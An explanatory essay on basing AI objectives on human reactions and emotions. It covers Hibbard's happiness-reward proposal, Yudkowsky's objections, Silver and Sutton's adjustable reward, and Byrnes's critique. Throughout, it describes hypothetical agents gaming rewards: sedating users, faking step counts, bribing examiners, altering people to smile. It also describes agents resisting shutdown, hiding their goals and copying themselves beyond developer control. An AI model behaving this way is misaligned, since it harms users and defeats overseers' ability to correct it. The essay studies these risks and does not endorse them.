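# Grounding AI objectives in human preferences and emotional reactions

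## What it means to base an AI's objective on human reactions

Several artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have proposed keeping powerful systems safe by basing their objectives on how people react. Reaction signals are a person's measurable responses to events, such as a smile, a cry of distress, a heart rate, a complaint, a star rating or a click on a link. The approach is attractive because nobody knows how to write down in advance, in a form a computer can use, everything that makes a person's life go well, but people show a good deal of it in their faces and choices.

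The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that machines should act to produce happy faces and voices, and Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future systems to respond to signs of human distress. Whether using these reactions makes a system safe depends on how they affect its choices. They can do so in several ways that everyday language doesn't distinguish.

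### An agent and its objective

Suppose the heating controller in a family's house reads the thermometers, a clock, the weather forecast and a dial the family uses to ask for more or less heat. It uses these to predict how warm each room will be under each boiler setting, and then it picks a setting. A system that observes, predicts and chooses in this way is an agent. Its predictions alone don't determine its choice, so it also needs an objective, which is whatever its choices are organised to bring about, such as a warm house, a low bill, or some mixture of the two.

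The manufacturer can write the objective by hand, or the controller can acquire one through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a number it receives afterwards, called the reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. Here the manufacturer might give one point for every hour in which nobody touches the dial, assuming that comfortable people leave it alone.

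The points a controller earns in the present hour are a poor guide to what it should do now. Warming an empty house at five o'clock earns nothing extra at the time, but it prevents a rush to the dial when the family comes home at six. A learning controller therefore estimates the reward still to come from each situation and uses this estimate, called its value function, to compare plans. The value function's scores can differ from those of the reward function it was learned from. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. On his account, the brain's innate reward function would score the drug as good, but the learned value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines the choice. Some addicts also take naltrexone,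 which Byrnes describes as in effect editing their own reward function. The example depends on his view that the brain is a reinforcement learner, but software that plans with a learned value function has the same structure.

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, adds the utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Suppose a comfortable family with a low bill scores 10, a comfortable family with a high bill scores 7, and a cold family scores 2. A cheap boiler setting with a 90 per cent chance of comfort and a 10 per cent chance of cold has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so an agent with this utility function prefers it to an expensive setting that guarantees comfort and scores 7. This utility function scores states of the family and the house, whereas the learning controller's points are tied to a dial.

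Textbooks often describe reward as the learner's goal, which makes it easy to confuse reward with objective. In 2026 slides on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agents, de Font Reaulx sets out two demands on reward that are in tension. It should be a simple signal that updates the learner, and it should also be what the learner tries to achieve. A point for an untouched dial easily meets the first demand. But one has to examine the trained controller to find out whether it tries to bring about untouched dials, warm rooms, or something else that happened to accompany both.

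### Training and operation

A human reaction can reach a learning system during training or during operation. During training, the reaction can affect the reward, and a procedure adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns observations into actions, so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more likely. During operation, the parameters usually stay fixed, and a reaction is another input, like the weather forecast. If someone turns up the heating dial in January, the trained controller may well respond, but its earlier training determines how it responds.

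*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that illustrates the difference. In training, the agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed between episodes, and it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. The experimenters then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and losing points, even though its observations included its past reward. Negative reward can change an agent when a training procedure uses it to update the agent. At test time the reward was only an observation, and training had not produced an agent that acted on it.

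The boundary between training and deployment is not always sharp. Silver and Sutton count any adaptation to experience as learning, whether it changes the parameters or happens "in context", through the running record of events that the system takes as input. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes offline training, in which an agent gathers data and learns in separate phases, from online learning, which continues during deployment. People keep some control over an online learner's parameters, but only after the agent has acted. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent that never stopped learning earned points by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As it became skilled, it usually felled every tree, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned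 to chop sparingly. When the experimenters set the regrowth rate on bare ground to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and nothing it learned later could bring them back.

### Four routes from a reaction to a choice

The usual example of an objective gone wrong is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips and which turns more and more of the world into them. Suppose such a machine can see people, and its work has begun to distress them. Their distress could affect the machine in four ways, which notation from Everitt and colleagues helps to separate. They write the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a group of settings that determines which reward function applies. For the paperclip machine, S includes the number of paperclips and the look on people's faces, and Θ sets how much each counts.

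**Human reactions can serve only as observations, while the objective stays fixed.** In this case, S contains the faces, but Θ gives them no weight. The machine detects that people are upset and predicts that they may cut off its electricity. To make more paperclips later, it slows production until they calm down. This changes its behaviour but not its objective, although someone who saw only the slowdown could easily mistake it for concern.

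**The reward in training.** Trainers can give the faces a weight in Θ from the start. Each batch of paperclips that upsets onlookers then lowers the machine's score, and training shifts its parameters towards production plans that were followed by calmer faces. Silver and Sutton suggest using human reactions in this way, with users reporting whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts, and an assistant learning from the reports as reward. The machine could end up pursuing people's calm, calm-looking faces in front of its camera, or paperclips made where nobody is watching.

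**Evidence about preferences.** An objective can refer to people's preferences without listing them. The designers leave Θ unknown but specify that the right Θ is the one that matches what these people want, and the machine assigns a probability to each candidate. Such an agent is called a value learner. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. When the drone learns where the customer is, it should change which delivery it scores as a success. A paperclip machine designed this way treats the distressed faces as evidence that people want fewer paperclips than it had estimated. It then makes fewer, because its objective was always to satisfy their preferences.

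Someone still has to build the link between faces and preferences. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes what one version would need: an identified part of the machine's world model that represents its operator, explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that representation, and a mechanism that changes how the machine rates outcomes to match those preferences. Without this mechanism, the machine's objective would stay the same however well it modeled its operator.

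**An input that rewrites the reward function.** The distress can also change Θ itself. A monitoring program, or a meeting of alarmed engineers, replaces "one point per paperclip" with "one point per paperclip up to a million", and the machine then trains on the new rule. The old rule gave it no credit for accepting the new one. As Soares points out, a system that picks actions by its current ratings will not automatically value the mechanism that revises those ratings, and it may give a high rating to an action that removes the mechanism. A value learner differs, at least in principle, because more evidence about preferences helps it pursue the objective it already has.

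Writers on the subject do not always say which of the four routes they mean. Silver and Sutton write that the reward function could change when people show signs of concern, which would mean rewriting the reward function. They also write that an agent could notice distress and modify its behaviour, which fits any of the four.

### How training can go wrong

Specification gaming is scoring highly on a reward function in a way that its designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. The heating rule has a similar flaw, because nobody touches the dial if the house becomes so unpleasant that the family moves out.

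Replacing a written rule with human judgement does not by itself close such loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues also describe an agent that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgements of its attempts. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns an objective that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. This can happen even when the reward function is faultless. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite a video game agent that earned reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which coincided with collecting the coin during training but not afterwards. The sphere-visiting agent had the same fault, since following its partner had always meant visiting the spheres in the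 right order during training. For a system that learns from smiles, the corresponding worry is that smiles and welfare may coincide during training but not afterwards.

Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for systems that stay competent. When the experimenters turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which they class as a failure of competence. The agent did worse when it followed the wrong partner, losing heavily where an idle or random agent would usually have scored zero or one. Ngo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better predictions of the world can cure incompetence, but if a system judges its plans by the wrong standard, better predictions only help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

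Reward tampering, a related term, means raising the reward by interfering with the process that produces it. An agent might alter Θ, by changing the reward program or the feedback that trains it, or corrupt the information about S that the program receives. When the reward depends on people's reactions, the people are part of that process too. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, which makes their preferences easier to satisfy. They treat tampering as one class of specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues limit the term to influence on the reward process itself and exclude exploiting a badly chosen rule. The narrower usage is more helpful for reaction signals, because a better rule would have stopped the block-flipping robot but would not protect the traffic system's users.

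### Three questions and the evidence for them

Disputes about reaction signals concern three questions. The first is whether evidence of human reactions can change what an optimising system pursues, and not just how it pursues it. The second is how modelling those reactions differs from caring about them. Modelling people means predicting how they feel and act, while caring about them means counting their welfare in one's objective for its own sake. A heating controller could predict when a grandmother will feel cold and still give her comfort no weight. The third is how far anyone can infer the right decision from preferences, whether people reveal them by choosing or state them in words. A thermostat turned up in the night may mean that the room is cold, that somebody has a fever, or that a toddler has been playing with the dial.

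These questions require different kinds of evidence. A philosophical argument can show that a system able to predict distress won't necessarily act to prevent it, but can't establish how often systems of a given design will fail to act.

Theorems give firmer answers when their assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams of an agent's situation to find designs under which tampering would not get the agent more reward, however capable it becomes. The diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists, and the analysis leaves out the possibility that training gives the agent a different objective from the one its designers specified.

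Experiments are most useful for testing that possibility, because an experimenter can vary one condition and observe the trained system. In a small grid world built by Shah and colleagues, agents earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, while an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. How far this result applies to much more capable systems is still a matter of argument.

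Deployed products involve many real people over years, but there is seldom a comparison group, and the makers' commercial aims make the evidence harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis, qualified with "if true", that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. Neither a theorem nor a grid-world experiment could confirm it.

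## Proposals to reward machines for human happiness, and the objections

Two proposals would make people's happiness and distress part of the reward for very capable machines. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made one in 2001. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, made the other in 2025. Both met much the same objections, and Hibbard eventually conceded part of the argument.

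### Hibbard's machines that love people

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected to governing machines by rules, such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law forbidding a robot to injure a human being. Laws are ambiguous, and somebody has to judge how they apply. Hibbard worried that a very intelligent machine would search its laws for loopholes, as a clever lawyer might. He also held that intelligence depends on learning, and that learning depends on values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. In animals these values include eating and avoiding pain. He therefore wanted engineers to choose a machine's values and let it learn its behaviour from them.

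In Hibbard's proposal, engineers first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness reinforces the machine's behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. In reinforcement learning terms, the recogniser becomes the reward function. The complex machine also learns to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict share prices, and its predictions count as reward too. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth.

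Suppose such a machine runs a hospital ward. One evening it dims the lights and detects fewer complaints and calmer faces, so it becomes more likely to dim them the next evening. With experience it may learn that a painful exercise on Monday leads to a happier patient on Friday, and recommend the exercise despite the patient's groans.

Hibbard recognised that a badly chosen reward could lead a machine to let people die. If three patients score 8, 7 and 1 on a happiness scale from 0 to 10, their average is 5.3. If the third patient dies, the survivors' average is 7.5, so a machine that maximises the average could do better by letting that patient die. In 2001 he proposed that the machine should instead resemble a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where one of them needs it, but he gave no formula for this. He also wanted machines to have no self-interested values.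 Even a wish for human company seemed risky to him, because some people want to be alone. A machine could instead value people wanting to be with it, which would lead it to make itself good company without forcing itself on anyone.

Three years later, Hibbard (2004) specified the reward more precisely in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. He proposed that only the happiness of all humans should reinforce the machine's behaviour in the world. Long-term happiness should count heavily, so that the machine does not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure, and unhappiness should count for more than happiness. The machine should also keep counting people after they die, at the unhappiest value on the scale. In the ward example, the dead patient would score 0 and the average would fall to 5.0, so the death would reduce the machine's reward. Hibbard left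 the details to politics, because he expected machines built without public control to serve the profits or power of whoever built them.

Hibbard's larger change in 2004 was to the recogniser. He had come to think that a fixed one was unsafe in a world that machine intelligence would be changing, so he replaced it with two sets of learning processes that run together. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and human agreement reinforces what it learns. The other learns how to act, and human happiness, as the recogniser currently defines it, reinforces what it learns. If patients on the ward start to show contentment in an unfamiliar way, they can correct the recogniser, and the machine's behaviour will follow. But only people the machine already recognises as human can give this agreement, so anyone it wrongly left out could not help correct the mistake.

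### What a set of examples leaves open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft chapter in 2006 that used Hibbard's 2001 article as an example of technical failure. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes the chapter's best-known passage, in which Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class. He then asked whether a superintelligence wired to that network would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

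Yudkowsky had two separate objections. One of them applies to any system that learns a category from labelled examples. Yudkowsky (2006) explained it in a mailing-list post with two small collections of pictures. The machine trains on the first collection, which has three smiles labelled "plus" and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled "minus". After it has become a superintelligence, it sees the second collection, which has 18 unlabelled pictures, including two new smiles, three smileys and several galaxies and nanofactories. The table describes two rules that the machine might have learned.

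| Rule | Training pictures sorted correctly | New pictures counted as smiles |
|---|---|---|
| A smiling human face | 15 of 15 | 2 |
| Any face-like pattern with an upturned mouth | 15 of 15 | 5 |

The training pictures give no reason to prefer the first rule. There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort 18 new pictures into two groups, and the 15 labelled pictures are logically compatible with all of them. A learner can generalise only because its design favours some rules over others. Whether it favours the rule its trainers intended depends on the learner, and the trainers cannot find out by checking its answers on the training set.

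Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, and the network learned to detect clouds. He claimed that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same examples. His argument does not support so strong a claim, because if the examples fit several rules, a different network might have learned the right one, although its trainers could not have been sure that it had.

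Hibbard first answered that Yudkowsky had assumed a poorly built recogniser. In *Re: Two draft papers*, posted on 5 June, Hibbard (2006) wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley-faces. In his public reply, he added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a face.

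The charge of contradiction fails against the 2001 design, which has two parts. The planner is superintelligent, but the engineers fixed the recogniser in place after relatively simple machines had learned it. The planner's intelligence does not improve the recogniser, just as a brilliant sales force does not improve the crude bonus formula that sets its pay. Yudkowsky (2006) similarly wrote that the machine does not receive its code to review and hand back if the code does the wrong thing. He also distinguished telling two pictures apart from classifying them. Any program can establish that two images differ by comparing their pixels, but putting one with the smiles and the other with the boats requires a rule, and the examples had not settled which rule.

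Hibbard (2006) gave a better answer in a later post, dated 15 June. He pointed out that people constantly depend on agreeing with one another about classifications, and that they agree well enough to understand each other. If agreement with humans reinforces the machine's classifications, it will learn to classify as humans do wherever they have a consensus. He added that there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley-face is not a human.

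The 2004 design handles the two-collection example, provided that people see the new pictures and give their opinion. They would tell the machine that a smiley is not a happy person, and the recogniser would adjust. But timing remains a problem. A machine at an early stage cannot make molecular smiley-faces, as Yudkowsky observed, so nobody has occasion to label them. Once it can make them in vast numbers, the frowns of its alarmed trainers count for little against so many smiley-faces. A cautious machine would show people a sample first, but Hibbard's design gives it no reward for asking, because it rewards actions only for producing happiness as the recogniser currently defines it.

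Yudkowsky thought the second layer moved the problem from defining happiness to defining agreement. If agreement reinforces the definition of happiness, the machine needs a rule for what counts as agreement, and it might settle on one that tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" would satisfy. Hibbard could reply that the human consensus about loudspeakers is as clear as the one about smileys, but the machine would have to learn that consensus before it could build the loudspeakers.

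The two men also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Hibbard regarded reinforcement learning as a general framework that included evolution and the scientific method, and he complained that the failure of one primitive network could not discredit it. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had not presented any algorithm that avoided the fault. Both criticisms were right, since the two-collection example shows that a learner can pick the wrong rule but not how often a good learner would, and Hibbard's confidence rested on algorithms he described as unknown.

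### Real smiles produced by other means

The second objection holds even if the recogniser never makes a mistake. Yudkowsky raised it in May 2003, in a message that Hibbard quotes and answers in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). Yudkowsky wrote that a machine rewarded for happiness in human faces, voices and body language could satisfy the reward with "euphoride", his name for a drug that produces bliss. He also mentioned miniature mannequins, which would work only if the recogniser were faulty. The drug would work regardless, because a drugged person is human and is smiling. Yudkowsky later gave a more gruesome version, in which a machine whose concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly wires a person's face into a permanent grin and then mass-produces the result. While such a machine was still weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would look like a success.

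The problem here is what the machine can do to the people it observes. Better labels and a wider consensus can correct a faulty concept of a smile, but they can't solve this problem, because the machine has already labelled everything correctly.

Hibbard replied that the objection applied only to an unintelligent machine, one that reacts to each stimulus and seeks immediate satisfaction. He argued that intelligence consists of having a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions. A mind with a good model, in his view, will connect human happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with hunger, loneliness and drug addiction. He compared such a mind to a baby, whose simple values about warmth, milk and touch grow into a rich attachment to its mother. He also saw his own case as an example. He loved the sound of happiness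 in his wife's voice, and it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

A machine rewarded for smiles might come to value friendship and freedom for their own sake, much as people who refuse an addictive drug, in Byrnes's example, have learned values that overrule their innate reward. But nothing in Hibbard's design makes this happen. An accurate model of the world contains every cause of smiling, including drugs and surgery, so a machine that uses the model to find what produces the most reward will find those too.

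The heavy weight on long-term happiness, which Hibbard added in 2004, protects people against a drug that wears off but increases the danger of a permanent alteration. Suppose a good ordinary life scores 8 points a year for each person, while an operation scores 0 in the year of recovery and 10 in every year after that. The ordinary life scores higher over two years, by 16 points to 10, but the operation scores higher over 50 years, by 490 to 400. Hibbard's marriage is also a poor guide, because a husband has many feelings about his wife besides pleasure in her voice, whereas Hibbard wanted human happiness to be the only value behind the machine's actions in the world.

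By June 2006 he had come close to making this objection himself. He wrote that a superintelligence might realise that people would be happier in some other physical form, and might alter its recogniser or build a successor so that people in that form would still count as human. At the time he took this as a reason to let the recogniser keep learning. He also wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that.

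In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that the machine would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction", the phrase he had used for its reward in a 2008 version of the proposal. He regarded this as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011, and he withdrew the proposal in favour of a new design. He still called the claim about smiley-faces an error, though one that no longer mattered. This was consistent, because a machine can alter people to make them easier to satisfy without confusing them with anything else.

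### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton turned to human reactions for a different reason. They mainly want to build agents that go beyond what people know, and they think human ratings hinder this. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant cannot discover a treatment that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A tutoring agent's reward could come from its pupil's exam results, and a scientific agent's from measured levels of carbon dioxide. The headache and cake reports mentioned earlier are also grounded, because the person has already taken the medicine or eaten the cake.

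No single measurement can serve as the reward for an assistant that must pursue whatever goal its user has, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that is itself a neural network. It takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number. If a user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and those reports adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the goal at the top and measured signals at the bottom. They expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

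In an invented example of how the correction should work, the network starts by giving one point for each thousand steps a day and one point for each hour of sleep. A punishing plan with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 25, and a moderate plan with 10,000 steps and 8 hours scores 18, so the assistant recommends the punishing one. After the user complains of exhaustion, the network cuts the value of a thousand steps to half a point and raises the value of an hour of sleep to 3 points. The punishing plan still scores 25, but the moderate one now scores 29, so the assistant recommends the moderate plan instead.

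Silver and Sutton's proposal is close to Hibbard's from 2004. In both, people's feedback trains one part of the system to measure success, and a more powerful learner then tries to maximize that measure. Hibbard wanted a single standard, everyone's happiness, while Silver and Sutton want one that each user can set.

They say the arrangement has a safety benefit because people can often correct a misaligned reward function step by step. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. As with human goals, they add, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also admit that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, which matters a good deal because the scheme relies on intervention.

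Silver went somewhat further on Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes transcribes. Discussing the example of a machine that paves the world with paperclips, he imagined a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being and which understands people's signals of distress and happiness. As soon as its paperclips began to distress people, he said, it would change the combination of signals it was optimising and turn to something less destructive. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and said that an enormous amount of research remained to be done.

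The argument depends heavily on the premise that the system's overall goal is human well-being. A system with that goal has every reason to attend to distress, but the adjustable reward was supposed to explain how to give a system that goal.

### Byrnes on forced signals and late corrections

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of powerful AI. But he thinks their plan for controlling the agents would fail, and he asks the two researchers to write down the reward function so that others can look for ways to game it.

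He begins with the fitness assistant. A sufficiently capable agent could raise its reward by forcing the user to do cardio training forever under threat of death, and by stopping the user from switching it off. If the reward reads steps from a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could use sedatives to increase the user's hours of sleep. An agent with five years to teach somebody Spanish could copy itself, earn or steal money all over the world, and use some of it to bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force people to give good feedback. Adding signals of happiness and distress gives it a reason to alter the people who produce them, a flaw Hibbard had acknowledged 13 years earlier.

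Silver and Sutton could answer that the upper level exists to catch such problems. Byrnes interprets that level as a small learning system inside the reward function, though he warns that he may have misread a vague description. The user presses one button for "good" and another for "bad", and the system adjusts the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. Byrnes calls the set of available rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every setting of the weights rewards dangerous behaviour, a clever method of choosing among the settings is worthless.

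Suppose the fitness agent sedates the user for 14 hours a day and straps the tracker to a machine that registers 60,000 steps. This plan scores 74 under the original weights and 72 after the correction, far above either honest plan. Because it beats them on both measurements, it will score highest whatever positive weights the user chooses.

A neural network can do more than add up weighted measurements, however. It could take the user's complaints as an input and deduct points for sedation. Byrnes expects the agent to then find another trick that the rule doesn't forbid, such as a sedative that leaves the user unable to complain. He doesn't prove that every possible reward function has such a gap, but he challenges others to produce one that doesn't and promises to show how an agent could exploit it. Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disputed who bears the burden of proof, but here the critic has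 the stronger case for leaving it with the designers, because they propose to build the agent.

Developers currently fix bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by going in circles while on fire, which its developers could fix by adding waypoints along the course. He expects this approach to work well, and profitably, for quite a while. In the discussion under his essay, he also expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 language model, without new ideas, because feedback against flagrant lying is as easy to provide as feedback on a math answer.

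On his account, the routine fails once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate what its developers will do. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, and an agent that expects its developers to edit it will plan for that too. It may hide its goals while it gathers resources and copies itself to computers they don't control. After the agent carries out the plan, the reward function will score it badly and the score will update the agent's value function, but by then the update may no longer matter. Yudkowsky had raised the same objection in 2006 about frowns that arrive after the smiley-faces.

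The central disagreement about correction by distress signals is over when the distress would come. Silver and Sutton need it to come while people can still change the reward, but a capable agent with a bad objective would have reason to delay it. They do mention that experiments in the physical world take time however intelligent the experimenter is, which naturally slows an agent down. That would give people longer to notice something wrong, but it helps much less if the agent is keeping them content in the meantime.

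One of several repairs Byrnes discusses is to reward the agent only for results in the near future, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, which would remove much of its motive to seize control. Some of Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind had studied a similar method, called MONA. They consider long-term strategies that people can't understand a danger to avoid, whereas Silver and Sutton want agents to discover such strategies. Byrnes accepts that short horizons might be safer, but he doubts that an agent limited to them could become generally intelligent. He thinks a good reward function probably exists, because some people are both capable and kind. Nobody knows what in the brain's reward system makes kindness attractive, and he has been trying to find out.

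Byrnes makes a much stronger case that the proposal gives no good reason for trust than that disaster is the default. He writes that if a future agent of this type seems nice, one can be "all-but-certain" that it is pretending, unless somebody invents new techniques first. His argument doesn't justify that much confidence. In his examples of gaming, the agent seeks high reward, but he also holds that training can produce an agent whose learned values differ from its reward. These two problems might offset each other. Byrnes considers this unlikely, and he may well be right, but nobody has built such agents and neither side has an experiment that would settle the question.

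### Sutton's reply and Silver's company

In his essay, Byrnes disagrees with a talk in which Sutton asked whether the threat people see in AI systems is a property of the systems or something people project onto them, given that the systems "don't even exist yet". Byrnes responds that Sutton and Silver, in their chapter, predict what future agents will be able to do by reasoning about the agents' algorithms, and that one can reason about the agents' motives in the same way. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered in a thread there. Byrnes linked to both from the essay on 25 April 2025.

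The disagreement is partly about what a good outcome would be. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that granting autonomy to advanced AI agents may one day be desirable, and even necessary. Someone who holds that view will see less of a defect in a reward that leaves an agent partly independent of human wishes. The view does not answer Byrnes's worry about agents that kill people, though Sutton has denied arguing for human extinction.

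Silver has started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build agents that learn from experience. In January, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup* (Kahn, 2026) reported his departure from Google DeepMind to found the company. By April it had raised $1.1 billion in seed funding at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Wired's interview with him, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. In the interview, he described the company's mission as "making first contact with superintelligence".

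In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write on behalf of the investment firm Sequoia that Ineffable Intelligence's "superlearner" will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills upwards, with no pre-training. Byrnes is fairly relaxed about the friendly manner of today's language models because they take most of their behaviour from human writing. A system that starts without human writing can't learn its manners that way, so its conduct towards people will depend much more on its reward and training environment.

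When Wired asked Silver about safety, he gave a different argument from the one on the podcast. He said that developing the technology inside simulations will help, because developers will be able to see how an agent behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones. This approach relies on people inspecting the agent beforehand, not on the agent responding to their distress. One advantage is that a mistake in a sealed simulation injures nobody. Another is that developers can give an agent power over weaker agents to see how it behaves, which would be reckless to try with human beings.

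Testing an AI in simulation also repeats the routine of training, watching and correcting in a safer place, so Byrnes's objection about capable planners applies if the agent can work out that somebody is watching. Even an agent with nothing to hide could pass for the wrong reason. The sphere-visiting agent described earlier behaved perfectly until the experimenters, who knew which part of the situation to change, gave it a bad partner. Developers who use a simulation to predict how a superintelligence will treat people have to guess which differences between simulated weaklings and real people will affect its behavior.

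## Whether understanding what people want gives a machine a reason to provide it

Hibbard and Silver both expected that a machine with a good enough understanding of people would treat them well. Hibbard's machine would learn how much friendship and freedom contribute to happiness, and Silver's would recognize that its paperclips were upsetting people. But one can understand people and still exploit them. A good poker player can tell how badly her opponent needs to win a hand and use that to take his money. To act for people's benefit, a machine needs something besides an accurate understanding of them. The dispute is over what that is and whether great intelligence would produce it.

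### Hume's gap and the motive to do what is right

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. "Mrs Patel is in pain" and "this tablet would relieve her pain" do not together entail that anyone ought to give her the tablet. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that one ought to relieve pain when one easily can. Even if a machine learned what everyone wants and which actions everyone calls wrong, no claim about what it ought to do would follow from those facts by logic alone.

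Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that concluded it ought to fetch the tablet would be motivated to do so. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement motivates whoever makes it, at least a little and at least if they are thinking rationally. On their view, someone who calls lying wrong but feels no reluctance to lie has not really judged it to be wrong. Externalists hold that the motive comes from a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right, which a person may lack. Their favourite example is the amoralist, who agrees that theft is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal. Hume is usually read as thinking that people use reason to discover facts and the means to their ends, but that the ends themselves must come from a passion.

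Externalism allows for a machine that knows what is right and does something else. Internalism offers limited protection against such behaviour. If a machine answers every ethics question correctly and then poisons a reservoir, an internalist can say that it never made a moral judgement and only predicted which actions people call wrong. That may be correct, but it doesn't make the machine less dangerous. Internalism would rule out such a machine only if any agent clever enough to plan the poisoning must also make moral judgements of the kind that motivate. Some followers of Immanuel Kant think that reason commits every rational agent to morality, but nobody has shown that skill at planning requires reason in their sense.

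### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom named the modern version of the problem with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so someone who counts kindness as part of intelligence is using a different definition, which doesn't refute the thesis. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to represent. "In principle" means that the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

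Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), defend a slightly stronger version in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that it is almost never much harder, in principle, to pursue a goal for its own sake than as a means to something else. Their example is a mind that makes tiny titanium cubes. A person who had to sell cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them efficiently, and would not stop after noticing that cubes are boring. The same calculations could directly control another mind's actions, without a family or payment to motivate it.

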